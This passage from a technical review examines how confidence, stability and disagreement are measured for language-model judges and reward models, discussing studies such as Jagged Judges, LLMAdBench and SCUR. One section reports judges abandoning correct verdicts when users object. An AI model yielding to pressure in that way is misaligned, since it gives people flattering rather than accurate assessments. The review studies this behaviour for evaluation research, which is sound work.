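On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues compared the judges' predictions with the average of the human votes, which reflects how people split. Using the means instead of the most probable scores reduced GPT-4o's mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097, and Llama's from 0.142 to 0.104. Each comparison had fewer than two votes on average, so much of the remaining error may be noise in the votes, but this noise affects both methods equally.

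They also tested whether a judge's distribution is wider when people disagree. Using 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several votes each, they calculated the rank correlation between the spread of the judge's distribution and the spread of the votes, where 1 would mean that both spreads put the comparisons in the same order. For GPT-4o the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the format and on whether the model reasoned first. For Llama-3.1-8B it was up to 0.24 when the model scored responses, but about zero when it chose between them directly. The distributions therefore contain only a little information about disagreement. In another test, the distributions predicted the human split on MT-Bench little better than a forecast that put all its probability on one verdict.

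The distribution also reflects biases unrelated to the responses. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 99, it gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 but only 0.002 to each number adjacent to a multiple of 5. Peaks at 85 and 90 may therefore reflect only a bias toward round numbers, rather than uncertainty about which score the response deserves.

### Simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues designed a confidence score that imitates asking several people. They give the judge five examples of choices that one human annotator made, then ask it to predict that annotator's choice on a new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the five probabilities. If the five probabilities for A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the verdict is A with confidence 0.68.

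This method takes five runs with longer prompts and needs labelled examples as well as the token probabilities. To check whether imitating individual people matters, Jung and colleagues also tried examples with majority labels and examples with random labels. The table gives GPT-4-turbo's results, including those on TL;DR, a set of summaries.

| Source of confidence | ECE, AlpacaEval | AUROC, AlpacaEval | ECE, TL;DR | AUROC, TL;DR |
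|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Examples with majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Examples from individual annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Simulated annotators cut ECE by more than half on both datasets. But random labels, which contain no information about anyone's preferences, gave 85% of that reduction on AlpacaEval and 75% on TL;DR, so most of the improvement in calibration didn't come from imitating real people.

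Random labels may help by making the judge less confident. When the five prompts lead to different verdicts, averaging pulls the result towards 0.5. Random examples may also make the annotator's choices look hard to predict. A fairer baseline would be token probability after temperature scaling, which needs some labelled pairs to set its constant but no examples in the prompt and no extra runs.

Real labels seem to matter more for finding mistakes, at least on TL;DR, where random labels raised AUROC by only 0.003 and real labels raised it by another 0.021. But on AlpacaEval, most of the rise came with random labels. These differences are small, and individual annotators' labels did little or no better than majority labels.

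Adding simulated annotators has a limited effect. On Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues withheld the least confident verdicts so that the rest would agree with people at least 85% of the time. They could keep 60.9% of verdicts with one simulated annotator and 63.2% with five, at more than four times the cost. With one annotator, the score is just a token probability from a prompt that contains five labelled examples.

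The method's confidence does seem to be related to human disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected votes from three to five new annotators on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority response when the judges were confident enough to give a verdict, compared with 81.5% when they were not. This gap is larger than it looks, because the majority in a panel of three would average 75% of the votes even if annotators in general were evenly split. The two groups of pairs did not differ significantly in how similar their responses were in length or wording. However, a difference between group averages doesn't show how well the score identifies individual contested pairs.

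The low ECE doesn't show that the score estimates p*(x) either. Jung and colleagues measured ECE against majority labels, which penalises even a perfect prediction of the human split.

Badshah and colleagues later got worse results from simulated annotators with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. On all three benchmarks, the method had a lower ECE than token probability but a lower AUROC. On MT-Bench, for example, the 14B model's AUROC was 0.600 with simulated annotators and 0.704 with token probability. This wasn't a full replication, because they counted the five verdicts instead of averaging the probabilities. Five votes can give a confidence of only 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so many right and wrong verdicts get the same score.

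### Bidirectional preference entropy

Badshah and colleagues propose a score that directly targets position bias. The judge sees the pair twice, once in each order. Let p₁ be the probability that it prefers a given response when that response comes first, and p₂ the probability that it prefers the same response when it comes second. Bidirectional preference entropy (BPE) is the entropy of their average:

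p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

BPE = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The score is 0 when the average is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the average is 0.5. A higher score means more uncertainty.

- If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85, they average 0.90 and BPE is 0.33. The judge prefers the same response in both orders.
- If they are 0.95 and 0.25, they average 0.60 and BPE is 0.67. The judge changes its verdict when the responses swap places, and the score is close to its maximum.

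Using only the first order would have given 0.95 in both cases. BPE distinguishes them but requires one extra run and, like token probability, access to the model's probabilities.

With two possible verdicts, the entropy always falls as the average moves away from 0.5, so it ranks pairs exactly as the averaged probability of the verdict does. Any advantage in AUROC must therefore come from using both orders. Badshah and colleagues use this averaged probability, not the entropy, to calculate ECE.

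In tests by Badshah and colleagues, BPE had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than token probability in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. The gains in AUROC were modest for three of the four judges, at most 0.027, but were between 0.047 and 0.073 for Qwen2.5-14B. They also write that BPE has a lower ECE than stated confidence in most cases, but their own results show the opposite in 7 of the 12. BPE is still much better at predicting which verdicts are wrong, since stated confidence had an AUROC near 0.5 throughout.

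Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses keeps information that comparing the two verdicts would lose. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which is strongly affected by position. Combining the verdicts from the two orders gave the right answer on 56.7% of RewardBench pairs, with ties counting half. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised this to 73.1%. When the verdicts conflict, the judge often favours the better response in one order more strongly than it favours the worse response in the other.

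BPE doesn't distinguish position bias from real indecision. A judge that gives 0.60 in both orders gets the same score as one that gives 0.95 and 0.25, although the first is consistently unsure and the second is strongly influenced by position. If position shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, as *BayesJudge* assumes, we should average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The 0.95 and 0.25 then imply an underlying preference of 0.72 rather than 0.60. Treating the two judges alike may be sensible when deciding whether to trust a verdict, but it is a problem when estimating how people split, because the score reflects the judge's position bias as well as the pair being compared.

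Swapping the order also doesn't correct biases that don't depend on position. A judge that strongly favours detail will prefer the long answer about necklaces in both orders, so its BPE will be low however much people disagree.

### Linear probes on hidden states

The methods so far use what a judge writes or is about to write. A probe instead uses the judge's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model calculates internally as it processes text. Radharapu and colleagues take the hidden state from a middle layer of the network at the last token of the judge's output. Their probe multiplies each number in this state by a weight and adds up the results to give a confidence between 0 and 1.

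The researchers chose the probe's weights to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts, each labelled right or wrong. The judge doesn't change and needs only one run per pair. But the method requires labelled verdicts and access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. Developers may also need a new probe whenever they retrain the judge.

Half of the training verdicts concerned human preferences, and the other half concerned questions with a correct answer. The probe therefore has to use the same kind of label to learn both the share of people who would agree with a verdict and the chance that a verdict is correct.

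The probe had the lowest ECE for six of eight judges on human preferences outside its training data. J1 is a family of models fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, vote share | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 58% | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 66% | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | 67% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 61% | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.066 |
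| J1 Llama 70B | 67% | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 66% | 0.195 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.089 | 0.325 | 0.058 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.171 |

For the two Qwen judges, the vote share did slightly better but took ten times as many runs.

Results were stronger on objective tasks, which included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For seven judges, the probe's ECE was below 0.08 and lower than that of any other method tested. GPT-OSS was the exception, with an ECE of 0.119 for the probe and 0.103 for the vote share.

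A probe that gives every verdict the same confidence can still have a low ECE on preferences, so a low ECE doesn't show that a probe's confidence is lower for doubtful verdicts. Radharapu and colleagues measured the probe's AUROC on JudgeBench and found values between 0.52 and 0.71. These were higher than the AUROC of stated confidence for six of the seven judges they compared, but by less than two percentage points for five of those six. On this evidence, probes improve calibration much more than they improve the detection of mistakes.

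The results on RewardBench also suggest that a probe partly learns how often the judge was right in training. J1 Llama 8B was right on 84% of these pairs, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, while the probe had an ECE of 0.190. If the probe was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.65, close to the judge's accuracy of roughly 60% on the kinds of pairs used for training. Radharapu and colleagues describe this underconfidence as useful when confident mistakes have serious consequences. But a probe trained on easy pairs could be overconfident on hard ones for the same reason.

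### What the scores were tested against

In most of these tests, a score does well if it predicts when the judge's verdict will differ from the label. Only the tests of score distributions directly compared a score with how several people's votes were divided, and the relationship was weak. Anyone who wants to estimate p*(x) with one of the other scores would first have to compare that score with vote shares on pairs that several people have judged.

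| Method | Runs per pair | What it needs | Main weakness | Target in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | Token probabilities | Position bias, and near certainty after written reasoning | Majority labels, preferred responses and correct answers |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text only | Often no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones | Majority labels, preferred responses and correct answers |
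| Vote share | 10 | Text only | Misses mistakes that the judge makes every time | Human preferences and correct answers |
| Score distribution | 2, one per response | Token probabilities | Favours round numbers and narrows after reasoning | Preferred responses, average human votes and the spread of those votes |
| Simulated annotators | 5 | Token probabilities and labelled examples | Most of the gain in calibration also appears with random labels | Majority labels, without ties |
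| BPE | 2, one per order | Token probabilities | Mixes position bias with indecision | Preferred responses, without ties |
| Linear probe | 1 | Hidden states and labelled verdicts | Depends on how often the judge was right in training | Human preferences and correct answers, reported separately |

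## Whether a verdict holds across repeats, orders, wordings and judges

Verdict stability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same pair of responses when the only changes are ones that don't affect the responses' quality, such as the run, the order of the responses or the wording of the instruction. Measuring stability takes no human labels, so it would be a useful substitute for asking people if stable verdicts are also the ones people agree with. If a judge's confidence also showed which verdicts are unstable, a single run would be enough to identify them.

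### Repeated runs

The simplest way to test whether a verdict holds is to ask the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. The responses were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

Yagubyan measures instability by the flip rate, the share of runs that do not give the judge's most common verdict on a question. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions had a rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, and rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

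If a judge gives its usual verdict 86% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, two runs will differ whenever exactly one of them gives the opposite verdict. That happens with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. The paper therefore understates how often verdicts change when it interprets the average as meaning that one evaluation in seven would change if someone ran it again.

Randomness in the model accounts for only part of this instability, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between runs. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 1 to 0, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process requests. If the order still varied in this test, position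 bias is at least as plausible an explanation. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, as we would expect from a judge that always picked the first response.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more repeatable. On average, the vote over three runs matched the majority of all 50 about 90% of the time, and the vote over 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 runs did not reach 95%. Yagubyan therefore recommends 50 runs for important comparisons that are close. But if a judge picks A in 52% of runs, it takes about 1,700 runs to be 95% sure of finding that majority. The near-even split is more informative than the verdict, and a few dozen runs are enough to show that the judge is close to undecided.

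The study had no human labels for these pairs, so it can't show whether the unstable questions are the ones that divide people.

### Swapping the responses

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order on eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their benchmark, *LLMAdBench*, compares chatbot answers that contain the same advertisement in different places: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. For each pair, the judges answered six questions, such as which version reads more naturally and which is better overall, and could declare a tie.

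Ai and colleagues then reran the whole evaluation with the two versions swapped. A judge that ignores order should change every "A" to "B" and every "B" to "A", and leave ties as they are. The swap error is the share of comparisons where this doesn't happen. It averaged 31.4% over the eight judges and was 24.4% for the most stable one.

Position bias probably accounts for much of this, but not necessarily all. Each judge saw each order only once, so a verdict could also change because the judge's answers vary between runs. A judge with no position bias would still have a swap error of 24% if it gave its usual verdict 86% of the time. Running each order several times would separate the two causes.

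The pairs in *LLMAdBench* also make stable verdicts unusually difficult, because the two versions differ only in where a short advertisement appears and a judge has little reason to prefer either. All eight judges had swap errors of at least 24%. Order mattered far less in *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta. Its judges classified single items, for example as toxic or harmless, after reading two opposing arguments in one order and then in the other. GPT-5.4 changed 1.9% of its verdicts and Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2.0%, and both models were also among the eight in *LLMAdBench*. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's rate of position bias on one task will hold on another.

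The judges in *LLMAdBench* also matched the human label on only 44% to 50% of the test comparisons when choosing among "A", "B" and "tie". Some disagreement is expected, because the benchmark's totals imply that only one person answered each question about each pair (258 conversations, six pairs, six questions and two ways of presenting the advertisement give exactly the 18,576 judgements collected). Even a judge that always gave the most popular answer would often differ from one person's choice. With only one human answer per question, we also can't check whether the judges reversed themselves mainly on comparisons that divide people.

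### Changing the wording or the task design

Yagubyan also tested two wordings of the same instruction on ten of the questions, running each judge 20 times per question with each wording. The majority verdict differed between the wordings in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two sets of 20 runs can easily have different majorities when the judge is almost undecided.

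Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, studied larger changes to the task with much more data. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. These are classifications rather than preferences between responses, but annotators often disagree about them too. Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions the same and varied three other features:

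- whether the model gave both labels in one answer, and in which order, or each in a separate answer
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six together
- whether it also had to state its confidence

These choices combine into 12 task designs, any of which a careful researcher might have used. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design. Agreement between repeated runs was high, with a median kappa of 0.91. To compare two designs, Reiter and colleagues took each model's most common label over the three runs, which removes some of the randomness. The median kappa was lower between designs, at 0.76, and lower again between a model and the majority of human annotators, at 0.54.

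The effect on totals was larger. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design, although the tweets were the same. To find out where this variation came from, Reiter and colleagues treated each estimated share as a sum:

estimated share = overall average + model effect + design effect + effect specific to that model and design + run effect

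The model effect is how far a model's estimates lie from the average over all models, and the design effect is how far a design's estimates lie from the average over all designs. The specific effect captures how a design affects models differently. For instance, showing six tweets at once raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. The run effect is the variation that remains when the same model repeats the same design. The variance of each effect, called a variance component, measures how much that source contributes to the total variation. The table gives the standard deviations (the square roots of these variances) in percentage points. "Task design" combines the general and model-specific effects of the design.

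| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which 3,000 tweets happened to be in the sample | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated run | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |
| All sources together | 6.53 | 9.03 |

Standard deviations from different sources must be squared before they are added. For offensive language, the total variance is 0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25² = 42.6, which gives a standard deviation of 6.5. Repeated runs contribute only 0.13 of this total, or 0.3%, so averaging many runs of one design would remove almost none of the uncertainty. A 95% interval extends 1.5 points on each side if it counts only the sampling of tweets, and 12.8 points if it includes every source.

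This decomposition understates how much repeated runs affect individual verdicts. Random changes between runs mostly cancel in an average over 3,000 tweets, whereas a design that makes a model stricter shifts many labels in the same direction. The kappas of 0.91 and 0.76 are a better guide to how often a single label changes. For preference judgements, the closest equivalent of the share of offensive tweets is a system's win rate on a benchmark. If judges respond to task design in the same way, two careful benchmarks could produce quite different win rates for the same responses, even if each gives almost the same result every time it is run.

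People are sensitive to task design as well. Earlier research had collected human labels for the same tweets using five versions of the task, and the standard deviation between versions was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 points for hate speech. For the models it was 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six designs that, like all the human versions, didn't ask for confidence. The comparison is rough because the human and model versions differed. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points, so trying out a task on human annotators doesn't show how a model will respond to it.

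### What stated confidence predicts

In half of the designs, the models stated a confidence between 0% and 100% with each label. Reiter and colleagues compared this confidence with four outcomes: whether the model gave the same label in another run, whether it gave the same label under another design, whether a randomly chosen annotator gave that label, and whether most annotators did. The table shows the ECE for each outcome, pooled over the seven models.

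| Confidence compared with agreement with | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and design, another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model, another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| One annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| The majority of annotators | 0.160 | 0.111 |

The models' stated confidence matched their agreement with themselves much better than their agreement with people. The ECE was lowest for agreement between designs, which suggests that stated confidence does measure stability across designs, contrary to what Reiter and colleagues conclude. The ECE was probably lowest there because models repeated their labels more reliably than their stated confidence implied, while agreement between designs was lower and so closer to that confidence.

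Reiter and colleagues also found that low stated confidence predicted which tweets would get different labels under different designs, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.93 depending on the model and the type of label. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.93 for both types, and even Llama 3.1 8B, by far the least stable model, reached 0.71 and 0.68. These results use each tweet's average confidence, so confidence from a single run would probably be a somewhat worse predictor. Stated confidence was a good guide to which labels would change on this task, but Badshah and colleagues found preference benchmarks on which it was no better than guessing at identifying wrong verdicts. The models and tasks were different, but the two findings are compatible, because a model's confidence can predict which of its verdicts will change without predicting which ones people would reject.

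Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled as hate speech by 1.0 point. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. If a developer rechecks every verdict with a confidence below 85%, the number rechecked will depend on the prompt format, so the threshold has to be reset whenever the format changes.

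### Disputing the verdict

Repeating or reordering a comparison gives the judge no new reason to change its verdict. In the main part of *Jagged Judges*, by contrast, nine recent models made 14 kinds of judgement, such as whether a response was unsafe or whether an AI had written a text, and then received objections to their verdicts.

A judge's stability under trivial changes was a poor guide to how it would respond to objections. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed about 5% to 6% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added irrelevant text to the prompt or reordered the arguments. After a single objection, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of the nine judges under trivial changes but ranked in the middle under sustained objections.

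Where the data included a correct label, 56% to 70% of changed verdicts moved away from it, depending on the kind of objection. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to give in that outweighs accurate reassessment. The objections did make the judges less accurate overall, but the figures don't show that right verdicts were easier to change than wrong ones. If a judge is right on 70% of items and changes its verdicts at random, about 70% of the changes will be from right to wrong, because 70% of its verdicts were right to begin with. If only 60% of the changes went that way, its wrong verdicts would have been more likely to change than its right ones.

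*Jagged Judges* also provides some of the most direct evidence that verdicts are less stable where people disagree. Three people had labelled each item in one of the safety datasets. When the judges had to choose between two verdicts and faced one kind of objection, they changed 37% of verdicts on items where the three people had split, compared with 27% where the people had agreed. The gap was about 10 to 15 points for the other objections too. The true relationship may be stronger, because three people will often agree by chance on an item that would divide a larger group. But a changed verdict is still weak evidence that an item is contested, because 27% of verdicts changed even when all three people agreed.

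The researchers chose mostly borderline items, so all of these rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. On a random sample from the same safety dataset, the share of verdicts that changed after fixed objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

### Stable verdicts that people disagree with

A judge can have a stable preference that few people share. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine people. All of them scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times.

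| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with average human score | Average amount above human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The judge that more often gave the same answer when asked again agreed less with people. Llama-3-8B did especially poorly on mathematics, where its scores correlated at only 0.03 with human scores.

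The study is small and somewhat unusual. A version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote all of the answers, and the judges scored them one at a time instead of comparing pairs. The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, which is surprisingly high for independent ratings on a 100-point scale. Two judges are too few to show that more stable judges generally agree less with people, but this one clear case is enough to show that repeatability doesn't guarantee agreement.

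Instability in a judge's verdicts is more informative than stability. If a verdict changes when the responses swap places, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong about which response most people prefer, unless people are evenly split. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge may be right, or it may be consistently applying the wrong standard, such as always choosing the longer response.

### Changing the judge

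Using a second model as a judge can reveal errors that the first makes every time. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa = 0.51). In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

Changing the judge adds more disagreement than the ten-point gap between this 76% and the 86% for repeated runs. The 86% is how often single runs match the majority of 50, whereas the 76% compares two majorities, which have already lost most of the randomness of single runs, so single runs by the two judges would agree less often than 76%.

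Agreement was lower still in *LLMAdBench*, where the average kappa between two judges was about 0.39. Some of the disagreement came from each judge's instability. Two judges that each reverse a quarter or more of their verdicts when the order changes can't agree very closely in any single order. Ai and colleagues could have reduced this effect by combining each judge's answers from both orders before comparing judges.

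### What agreement between judges is worth

Agreement among several judges is stronger evidence that a verdict is right if the judges make their errors independently, because they are then less likely to all be wrong in the same way. But language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train them on similar preference data, so they may share a bias toward long answers or misunderstand the same question.

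The standard way to express this is an effective number of judges. Suppose that n judges each estimate the share of people who prefer B, that their errors all have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the panel's average error is then:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With k judges whose errors were independent, it would be v / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as good as the panel:

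k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2.

| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 17 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 17 | unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5 |
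| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula describes averages, but correlated errors can weaken the evidence from a unanimous vote even more. If nine judges each pick the majority's preference 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 99.95% of the time. But suppose a shared habit leads all nine to the same verdict on half of the pairs, where that verdict is still right 70% of the time, and they judge independently on the other half. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.5. All nine are right on 37% of pairs and all nine are wrong on 15%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 71% of the time (0.37 out of 0.52), barely more often than a single judge's verdict.

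To estimate r, we need to know what people prefer as well as how much the judges agree, because two judges can agree either by being right or by making the same mistakes. In Tiwari's results, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with the human scores. If we remove the part of each judge's scores that the human scores predict, the remainders still have a correlation of 0.48, which would make the two judges equivalent to about 1.35 independent ones. This rough estimate comes from two small models in one small study, so it doesn't tell us the value of r for current judges on preference pairs.

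*LLMAdBench* gives an example of an error that current models share. When an advertisement wasn't marked as sponsored, people on the whole preferred it late in the answer rather than after the end. Seven of the eight judges preferred it after the end. Ai and colleagues convert the choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions. The position after the end scored 0.28 from people's choices and 0.69 from Claude Opus 4.6's. A majority vote can't correct a bias that most of the panel has. The vote of all eight judges was less accurate than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, trained on people's choices from the same benchmark.

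Panels can still help identify difficult cases, because correlated errors weaken the evidence from a split vote much less than the evidence from agreement. *Jagged Judges* tested which low-compute measurement best predicts the items on which verdicts will change under objections. Ignoring the sign, the size of the majority among the nine judges had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with how often verdicts changed, compared with 0.42 for consistency over repeated runs of the same judge and 0.37 for consistency between orders. So one run each from several models was more informative than many runs of one model. However, the repeated runs were at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it, which leaves little variation to learn from. Runs at a higher temperature might have predicted the changes better.

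### A risk score for each verdict

Ambiguity, disagreement between judges and sensitivity to conditions are all signs of a doubtful verdict, so it makes sense to combine them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) combines them into a score for how likely a panel's majority verdict is to be wrong, called Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR). Calculating it requires no human labels.

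The method starts with a statistical model of the judges' probabilities, which resembles *BayesJudge* in separating the pair from the biases of the judge. The log-odds that judge j gives to response A on item i under condition c are:

log-odds = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δc + κjc + noise

Here qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on item i, aⱼ is how strongly judge j follows that preference, and bⱼ is how much the judge leans towards A in general. A condition is a way of presenting the item, for example with the responses swapped or with stricter instructions. δc is the condition's effect on all judges, and κjc is its additional effect on judge j. After fitting the model to half of the items, Ba and colleagues predict each judge's probability on a new item from the other judges' answers alone. Each item then gets three measurements.

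**Ambiguity** is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is highest when the average is 0.5, either because all the judges are unsure or because they confidently disagree.

**Mismatch** compares each judge's own probability with the prediction from the other judges, using cross-entropy. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95, the cross-entropy is 0.20 when the prediction is also 0.95 and 2.19 when the prediction is 0.10. It is also fairly high (0.69) when the judge and the prediction are both at 0.5, so it doesn't measure mismatch alone.

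**Sensitivity** is the model's estimate of how far the judges' probabilities will move when the condition changes. It uses the larger of two percentiles, one for the effect of the conditions shared by all judges and one for the effects specific to each judge.

The three measurements have different scales, so Ba and colleagues replace each one with its percentile among a separate set of items, written as a number z between 0 and 1. The risk score is:

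SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_ambiguity)(1 − z_mismatch)(1 − z_sensitivity)]^(1/3)

Multiplying the complements gives a single very high percentile more influence than averaging would. On one pair from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the same response, but the human label favoured the other. The percentiles were 0.65 for ambiguity, 0.48 for mismatch and almost 1 for sensitivity. Their average is 0.71, but the risk score is 0.97, so the method would have sent this unanimous verdict to a person for review.

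Ba and colleagues describe that verdict as unstable across conditions, but the sensitivity measure doesn't quite show this. The model estimates a single effect of swapping the responses for the whole benchmark, not a separate one for each item. An item's sensitivity therefore depends on the panel's shared preference on that item, and not directly on whether the judges changed their verdicts. The same shift in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 much further than one near 0 or 1, so sensitivity must overlap considerably with ambiguity. Counting the reversals on each pair would measure instability more directly, and the data already exist wherever the judges saw both orders.

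Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks and compared it with four simpler measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the judges' average probability and the entropy of their votes. The table shows the best of the four in each case. The last two columns give the panel's error rate on the half of the items with the lowest uncertainty under each method.

| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | AUROC, best simple measure | AUROC, SCUR | Error in safest half, best simple measure | Error in safest half, SCUR |
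|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 0.674 | 0.696 | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 0.728 | 0.732 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 0.787 | 0.794 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 0.640 | 0.654 | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 0.603 | 0.632 | 17.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR was the best method on every benchmark, but usually by a small margin. Its average AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best single alternative, the entropy of the average probability. Computing that entropy takes one line of arithmetic and no statistical model. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² are uncertain because their test sets had only 83 and 40 items.

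Chatbot Arena is the benchmark closest to contested preferences. The panel of 17 judges disagreed with the human label on about a third of the pairs, and on about a fifth of those that SCUR rated safest. Each label records one user's choice, so some disagreements counted as errors may only reflect that user's taste, but the figures can't show how many.

The method also did better than the alternatives on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, where measures based on votes have the least information. But all of its information comes from the judges. Suppose all 17 confidently prefer the long answer about necklaces. The average probability is then far from 0.5, each judge matches the prediction from the others, and swapping the order barely changes a probability already close to 1. All three measurements will be low, and SCUR will rate the verdict as safe, even if people are evenly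 split.

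## Training judges and reward models to predict how people split

A model has to learn how people divide over a pair of responses from their votes, because comparing judges with each other can't show this. Training usually keeps only the majority label, which makes models overconfident. Several newer methods train reward models and judges to predict how the votes split.

### Rewards with a mean and a variance

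In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score, to account for hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. A response that some annotators love and others hate should get a wide distribution.

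In their mean-and-variance model, the score of response A follows a normal distribution with mean μA and standard deviation σA, and the model predicts both numbers. The probability that A beats B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 0.50 and 0.52 into 0.70. Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

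Giving each response a standard deviation as well as a mean solves the problem of the three recipes, which a single score could not. Suppose the mean is 0 for both the plain recipe and the one in verse, and 0.37 for the recipe with the tip. The standard deviation is 5 for the recipe in verse and 0.5 for the other two. The model then predicts that 70% of people prefer the recipe with the tip to the plain one, but only 53% prefer it to the one in verse.

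However, the votes on a single pair determine only the ratio inside Φ, so they can't distinguish indifference from strong but opposite preferences. Telling these apart requires data that compares each response with several others. Often each response appears in only one pair, and the model then has to estimate the spread from similar responses to other prompts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a categorical model, which assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. They trained both kinds on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models had no information about which question each annotator had answered. To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses'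 means. A lower r² means more hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
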